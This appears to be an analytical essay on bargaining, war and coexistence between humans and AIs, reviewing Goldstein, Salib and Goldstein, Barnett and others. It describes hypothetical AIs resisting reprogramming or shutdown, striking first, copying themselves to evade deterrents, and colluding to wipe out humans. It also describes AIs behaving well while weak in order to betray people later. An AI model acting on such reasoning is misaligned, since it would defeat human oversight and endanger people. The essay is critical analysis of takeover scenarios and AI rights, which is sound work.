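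Goldstein thinks a deal between humans and AIs would be harder to reach than one between countries. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's test score into its chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars between them to learn from. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be obedient tools. In the example, humans who were certain of victory would demand 80 per cent, and the AIs would accept the remaining 20 per cent only if they put their own chance of winning at 25 per cent or less.

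The balance of power could also change quickly. If the AIs' chance of winning rose from 30 to 90 per cent within a year, the AIs would then demand at least 72 per cent, leaving humans at most 28. Attacking now would be worth 56 per cent to humans, so they would have a reason to start the war, and AIs that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first. Fear of deaths could stop humans from attacking. If the war also had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, humans who expected to keep 28 per cent by waiting would do better to wait if their w was above about 2.2.

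A war between humans and AIs might be hard to limit. Human enemies often spare each other's civilians and cities because each has its own to lose. AIs may have neither, and their data centres may be inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do so.

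He suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster that humans would destroy if AIs attacked that city. The list would be a weak deterrent if AIs could copy themselves elsewhere before an attack, much faster than people could leave a city.

### Giving AIs a reason to keep the peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. A company that finds its AI has the wrong goals will want to reprogram it or switch it off, and the AI will want to resist.

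In their model, each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if both leave each other alone. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because the winner could destroy the courts meant to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI invents a vaccine in return for computing power. Each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more from trade than it would have from a successful attack.

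They leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed for peace. This is too optimistic. If each exchange counts for more than 0.06 per cent less than the one before, all future trade is worth less than 5,000, no matter how long it lasts. With one exchange a week, that is a discount rate of only about 3 per cent a year. A small chance each week that the trade will end has the same effect. The numbers are only illustrative, but the result shows that trade may not restrain impatient AIs, or AIs that expect to stop needing people.

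Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today, and Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In these cases, though, both sides still had something to sell.

People might still have something to sell to AIs that did every job better. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour will pay an accountant $300 for a tax return that she could do herself in half an hour, because she would lose $500 in fees by doing it. An AI that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its own computing power for more valuable work. But if it was short of energy, it would gain more by taking the energy that keeps people alive.

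Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, makes a similar case for giving AIs legal rights. An AI of human ability that wanted paperclips could get more of them by earning money and buying them than by stealing and risking deactivation. Steven Byrnes replied in a comment that this depends on the crime. Suppose an AI could double its wealth by releasing a pandemic, but had a 40 per cent chance of being caught and losing everything. Releasing the pandemic would leave it with 1.2 times its present wealth on average. People could pay the AI not to do it, but the AI could demand more five minutes later. Byrnes also argued that selfish AIs could all gain by agreeing to wipe out humans and divide their property.

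Rights could also make AIs harder to stop. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs inalienable ownership of the computing resources they need to exist. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the worry that AI rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system by arguing that the law can balance AIs' rights against people's, as it already does when human rights conflict. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private.

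### Whether a stronger AI would keep its word

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if an AI can defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and has no use for human work. If the first AIs considered for rights are that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." Goldstein also excludes such AIs from his bargaining model, because they would no more bargain with humans than people bargain with the ants they step on.

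AIs of moderate strength might use their wealth to become that powerful. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein suggest banning AIs from improving themselves without human oversight. They also suggest a system that would cripple advanced chip production if humans were about to lose a war. This could deter an attack, but only until the AIs learned how to disable the system or no longer needed the factories.

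*Against Coercion* argues that superintelligent AIs would have a reason to keep a contract with humans, because the contract would also protect them from each other. An AI might indeed worry that others that betrayed humans would betray it next. But the AIs could make a separate contract that left humans out.

Surrender requires trusting the AI, which limits how far fear of deaths can justify it. Suppose humans have an even chance of keeping control if they resist, and on average half of them die if they lose. If they surrender, everyone lives unless the AI breaks its promise and kills them all.

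| Chance that the AI breaks its promise | Smallest w at which people should surrender |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 20% | 10 |
| 25% or more | None |

At 25 per cent or more, surrendering would kill at least as many people on average as resisting, and people would also lose control. The AI's good behavior beforehand would do little to reassure people, because an AI that planned to kill them later would also behave well while it was weak.

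### Living with a small share

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that humanity will probably survive the arrival of superintelligence with a tiny share of the universe's resources and no other restriction on how well people live. Farms treat animals badly because doing so is profitable, but superintelligent AIs would gain nothing from people and so would have no reason to make them suffer. To keep people alive, the AIs would need to care about them only slightly, as people might care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if keeping it alive was safe and took almost no resources.

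A commenter objected that this requires AIs to value humans within a narrow range, since they would let humans die out if they valued them a little less and share power if they valued them a little more. But if human survival takes a billionth of all resources, the range isn't so narrow. An AI willing to use anything from a billionth to a thousandth of all resources on humans would keep them alive and still hold at least 99.9 per cent.

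Whether people should be content with so little depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. According to the essay, about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, so a billionth would be about four. If every galaxy is worth the same, people would lose almost everything. But suppose that a galaxy has 100 billion stars, and that each tenfold increase in the number of stars, starting from one, adds the same value. Four galaxies would then provide more than half the value of having them all.

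According to the essay, even with four galaxies, no human could ever grow into a mind as powerful as the ruling AIs, because that takes more matter than humans would have. In the very distant future, when resources run out everywhere, their small share would also limit how long humans could live.

The essay adds that AIs could rule the universe and still let weaker minds make their own decisions. This might satisfy people who want to govern their own communities, but not those who want humans to decide what happens everywhere else. The AIs could also withdraw this freedom. Some people would probably refuse AI rule however comfortable it was, as most Ukrainians refused a Russian-controlled government. A promise of safety might make them angrier, as it did in the research Atran describes.

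An AI could also preserve humanity without saving anyone now alive. A comment by the essay's author describes an AI that lets everyone die and later recreates humanity from genetic data and internet archives. For someone who counts only present lives, this is as bad as any other way of killing everyone. Someone who wants humans to exist in the distant future, and doesn't mind who they are or who rules them, might lose very little.

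The essay's author would rather wait, because humanity might keep far more than a sliver of the universe if it delayed building superintelligence, even by 1,000 years. But everyone now alive would probably die before then, so someone who counts only present lives should prefer a sliver within ten years. The author doubts that many people seriously hold this view, because so few sign up for cryonics, which freezes the dead in the hope that future technology can revive them. One commenter said he had declined because he doubted both that a revived copy would really be him and that anyone would keep the freezers running through a period of upheaval. People with such doubts might still accept an AI's offer to keep them alive.
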